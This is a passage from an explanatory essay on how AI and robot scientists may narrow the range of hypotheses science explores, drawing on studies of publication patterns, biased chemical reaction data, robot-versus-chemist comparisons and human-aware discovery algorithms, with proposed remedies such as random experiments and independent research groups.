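Scientists have strong incentives to work where data is plentiful. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project 1.37 years sooner. The advantage in papers and citations remained among scientists with similar early careers, which makes it less likely that it arose only because able and ambitious scientists were quicker to adopt AI.

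The finding about topics is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Hao and colleagues write there that adopting AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", but they compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, not science before and after AI. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't make the whole narrower. Science loses topics only if the scientists who used AI would otherwise have studied more varied topics, and nobody knows whether they would have. Some of the 4.63 per cent may also reflect shared vocabulary, since two papers that both describe neural networks will look similar to a text-reading program even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully establish cause and effect.

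Hao and colleagues also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing an ordinary one, so AI papers did lead to further research. But the papers citing an AI paper referred to one another 22 per cent less often. Hao and colleagues call such groups "lonely crowds", in which many people build on the same famous result without noticing each other's work.

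In such a crowd, two teams may do the same work without knowing it. To look for this, Hao and colleagues compared 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same earlier work. The closest pair that didn't cite each other were 77 per cent closer together than the closest pair that did. This is weaker evidence of duplication than it seems, because there were more than ten times as many pairs that didn't cite each other, and the closest pair in a larger group will usually be closer. The comparison also covered papers in general, not only those that used AI.

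Most of the period the study covers came before language models, and its results for the years since 2023 are preliminary. A tool that classifies images needs a large set of images, so it attracts people to topics that have one. A robot scientist might weaken this effect because it can collect new data, or strengthen it because it will collect the kinds of data its instruments can measure.

Scientists might not notice the narrowing. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They compare this narrowed research to a farm that grows a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to a single disease. As an example from before AI, they describe how researchers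 in the social sciences came to rely less on observing people's behaviour and more on asking about it when online studies became popular, because questionnaires are easy to put online.

A detailed record could strengthen this illusion. In the pathway example, a biologist who reads that the machine has examined 600 pathways and rejected 599 has good reason to be impressed, but she cannot learn from those entries that there are 400 others. Messeri and Crockett support their claim with reasoning and did not test whether scientists make this mistake. They also doubt that better models would solve the problem, since a more productive tool gives people even more reason to choose questions that suit it.

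### Human habits

The pathway example assumed that people choose at random from all 1,000 pathways, which overstates how widely they search. Suppose instead that biologists' training leads them to consider only 300 of the pathways, and that the machine can express 270 of these. Fifty random choices from the 300 would include an average of five that the machine can't express, rather than 20. Together, people and the machine would cover 630 pathways, and neither would try the other 370.

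Chemists do seem to have habits of this kind. In *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis*, Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019) studied crystals that chemists make by heating metal compounds in water with an amine, a type of molecule that contains nitrogen. The standard database held 5,010 such structures, made with 415 amines. The most popular 17 per cent of the amines appeared in 79 per cent of the structures. In the researchers' own laboratory, three students had recorded 557 attempts over three years to make one family of these crystals, nearly all at the same acidity, pH 8, because a published recipe had used it.

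The researchers tested whether the popular amines worked better than others and found no evidence that they did. They bought 55 amines, of which 27 were popular and 28 were rare in the database or missing from it. The two groups cost about the same. For each amine, they planned ten experiments with randomly chosen acidity and quantities, and they carried out 548 in all. They got at least one good crystal from 17 of the 27 popular amines (63 per cent) and from 21 of the 28 others (75 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

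A machine that learns from such data can learn the habits too. Jia and colleagues trained one set of programs on 467 of the students' experiments and another on 370 of the random ones, then tested the best program from each set on 110 new experiments with unfamiliar amines. The program trained on random experiments was right 79 per cent of the time, and the one trained on the students' experiments 69 per cent. Their predictions differed for 23 experiments. The program trained on the students' experiments predicted failure for all 23, but a good crystal formed in 16.

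The conditions in the 110 test experiments were also random, which favoured the program trained on random data. For two amines in further experiments, each program predicted successes that the other did not. The program trained on human choices did slightly better on these, with 16 correct predictions out of 20 against 12. Human experience was useful near the conditions people already knew but was a poor guide to what else would work. A laboratory that planned its research with the program trained on human choices would have wrongly ruled out many successful experiments.

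If a machine learns mainly from human records, its blind spots overlap with those of people, so the two are worse at correcting each other than their different abilities would suggest.

A machine that chooses its own experiments can do better. *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (Duros, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) compares people with a robot in a search for very large molecules of metal and oxygen. According to ChemistryViews' *A Variety of Polyoxometalates*, the robot covered a significantly broader range of conditions and found crystals where chemists would not have expected them. Chemistry World reported that its predictions of which experiments would produce crystals were also five percentage points more accurate than the chemists'. Leroy Cronin, who leads the group, had expected robots to be "more boring". He thinks trained chemists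 tend to move in small steps from what they know, whereas a robot can easily jump to very different conditions.

Two years later, Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019), in *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, had chemists and the algorithm work together on one such molecule. The teams predicted the outcome of experiments with 75.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.8 per cent for the algorithm alone and 66.3 per cent for people alone. This shows that people had knowledge the algorithm lacked, but not that the teams explored more widely, because a team could become very accurate about a small region.

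Machines can also broaden what people try. Some grandmasters, for example, learned chess ideas from AlphaZero that went against the usual principles of human play.

### How predictable are scientists?

In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), Jamshid Sourati and James Evans, who also worked on the study of 41 million papers, examined scientists' habits on a larger scale. If scientists mostly think of ideas close to their own work and their colleagues', a program with data on who has worked on what should be able to predict their discoveries. Sourati and Evans built a network linking materials, properties and authors that appear in the same paper.

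Their program takes random walks through this network. It might start with ferroelectricity, a property useful in sensors, and pick a random paper that mentions it. It then picks an author from that paper, another paper by the same author, and a material in that second paper. If many walks lead from the property to a certain material, many scientists are in a position to connect the two, so the program predicts that somebody soon will.

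Using only papers published before 2001, the program listed 50 likely materials for each of three energy-related properties. Sourati and Evans compared these lists with discoveries up to 2018 and found them, on average, about twice as precise as those of an earlier program that looked only at the words in scientific abstracts. In a test on treatments for COVID-19, between 36 and 38 per cent of the program's candidates entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10 per cent for the word-only program.

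A clinical trial shows that scientists thought a drug was worth testing, not that it worked, so the COVID-19 result is mainly evidence about what scientists pay attention to. One of the program's candidates was the hormone progesterone. Few papers had linked it directly to coronaviruses, but many walks connected the two through researchers who studied the immune system or differences between male and female patients. Two trials of progesterone began within about a year, partly because fewer women than men were dying of the disease.

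Scientists were predictable in this way long before robot scientists became common. A fair test of automation would therefore compare the range of hypotheses a machine tries with the range people try, rather than with every possible hypothesis.

### Can a machine make a scientific revolution?

The most important missing hypotheses may be those that need new concepts. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science, in which researchers solve problems within an accepted framework, from revolutions that replace the framework. For example, Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Nineteenth-century astronomers, working within Newton's framework, proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury. In 1915 Einstein explained the shift by the curvature of space and time, an idea that nobody could state in Newton's terms.

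After the 2009 papers on Adam and Eureqa, the physicists Philip Anderson and Elihu Abrahams objected in a letter to *Science*. They allowed that machines might contribute to normal science, but saw "no mechanism by which they could create a Kuhnian revolution" (quoted in *Communications of the ACM*). They also thought normal science added little to knowledge.

Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009), in *Make way for robot scientists*, a reply that King also signed, rejected this low opinion of normal science because it dismisses most of what scientists do. They conceded that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science, but argued that critics' failure to imagine a mechanism doesn't show that none exists. They proposed gradual improvement as a mechanism. Chess programs advanced from weak play to world championship level as hardware and software improved, and Byrne and colleagues think scientific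 ability forms a similar continuum, from Adam through most human scientists to Darwin and Newton. They added that people and machines together might make revolutions that neither could make alone.

The comparison with chess leaves out the main difficulty. Even a weak chess program can list every legal move, so chess programs improved by choosing better among moves they could already list. Even with faster hardware and a better selection rule, Adam could not have proposed that BCY1 controls other enzymes unless somebody had extended its model.

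Anderson and Abrahams were less convincing in seeing no mechanism at all. ILP programs can invent intermediate concepts, such as "parent" in the rules for family relations. These concepts usually combine terms the program already has, so they make some hypotheses much easier to find but add few that it could not already express. The neural network that Lipson's group trained on a video of a campfire went further by using variables that nobody had a name for. A language model can also define a new term in ordinary prose, as Einstein could.

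None of this amounts to a revolution. King told Communications of the ACM that Adam knew far more facts than any person but had no deep understanding of biology, which is probably necessary for using concepts in new ways. His reply to the physicists is best read as a reason not to rule out machine-made revolutions, but it doesn't estimate when they might come. Until then, a laboratory that relies on machines for its hypotheses should expect those hypotheses to stay within the concepts supplied by the machines' builders or training data.

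### What laboratories could do about it

The easiest remedy is to record more. Jia and colleagues point out that scientific publications leave out most failed experiments, although programs need them to learn which reactions work. A robot scientist can store its failures automatically. It can't list the hypotheses it is unable to express, but its builders can state what they left out of its model. If Adam's builders had noted in its record that the model contained no control mechanisms, a biologist would have known where to look for another explanation of the BCY1 results.

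The system can also store the probability it assigned to each result beforehand. In the example with explanations A, B and C, the machine without C gave the first result a probability of 6 per cent, which is unremarkable in a long series of experiments, but it gave the two results together a probability of about 0.5 per cent. A run of such improbable results suggests that the true explanation may be missing from the model, even though the machine now assigns A a higher probability. It could also mean that an instrument is faulty, so somebody has to investigate.

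Another remedy is to set aside some experiments for random exploration. Jia and colleagues recommend listing all the options, excluding those that are impossible, dangerous or too expensive, and drawing at random from the rest. Adam could have reserved 100 of its 1,000 daily experiments for this. If 2 per cent of the untried conditions produce an effect that the model can't explain, 100 random experiments would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of those conditions (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

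Random experiments improved the predictions in Jia's crystal study, but ChemistryViews reports that 100 purely random experiments brought no improvement in another crystal study, a search for large metal-and-oxygen molecules. One likely reason for the difference is that Jia and colleagues drew their conditions from a range centred on a published recipe. If crystals form in only a small part of a huge range of conditions, purely random experiments will mostly fail and give a program little to learn from. Random experiments seem to work best when people already know roughly where to look, which limits their value for finding something entirely new.

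Random experiments also don't supply new hypotheses. Adam could have tested yeast at random for years without proposing a control mechanism. But it might have collected results that its model predicted badly, and a person with a different model could have explained them.

Finding untried lines of research requires people who work independently of the machine. Research funders could pay some groups to write down their hypotheses before they see the machine's list, so that the list doesn't shape their choices. However, the crystal predictions were most accurate when people and the algorithm worked together. Funders might therefore prefer joint teams for reliable results in a known area, and separate groups to find new areas.

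Independent groups add less if they all have the same training. In the example with 300 familiar pathways, ten more groups of biologists would search the same 300. Messeri and Crockett recommend teams whose members differ in their disciplines, skills and life experience, and cite evidence that teams with varied ways of thinking solve complex problems better. Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had on average 31 per cent fewer junior scientists than other teams. If that continues, fewer newcomers may bring in other approaches, and fewer people may learn to check machines' work.

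Finally, developers can build programs that search for what people overlook. In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which cuts off blood flow to the fingers, with thick blood, while another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. No one had connected the two findings until Swanson proposed that fish oil might relieve the disorder. Later experiments supported him.

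Sourati and Evans automated this kind of search by reversing their prediction method. Their program looks for materials that seem relevant to a property but that few scientists are in a position to connect with it. A setting, β, controls how strongly the program avoids materials that scientists could easily connect with the property. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* reports that, among discoveries people eventually made, those with a higher β took longer to appear. As β rose, the program's proposals overlapped less with later human discoveries, but their estimated scientific promise fell more slowly than the overlap did. Over a range of settings, therefore, the proposals were unlikely to occur to people but still looked promising.

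The researchers estimated a drug's promise from how similar the proteins linked to it are to those linked to a disease. This is a reasonable first filter, but many drugs that pass it will fail in patients. To find out whether the overlooked proposals are worth the money, laboratories would have to test them alongside more conventional ones.

People should at least be able to understand these proposals. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science (2024)* describes the program as a "cultural alien" because it combines experience and literature that no single scientist has but produces hypotheses that scientists can follow. For example, a doctor who had never thought of the fish oil hypothesis could quickly understand it. The paper contrasts this with a possible "cognitive" alien, whose way of thinking would be foreign to people.

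The program can only connect materials and properties that have already appeared in papers, so it could have suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's disorder but not curved space as an explanation for Mercury's orbit. It would also be less useful if every laboratory used it with the same settings, because they would all move to the same neglected topics and leave others untouched.
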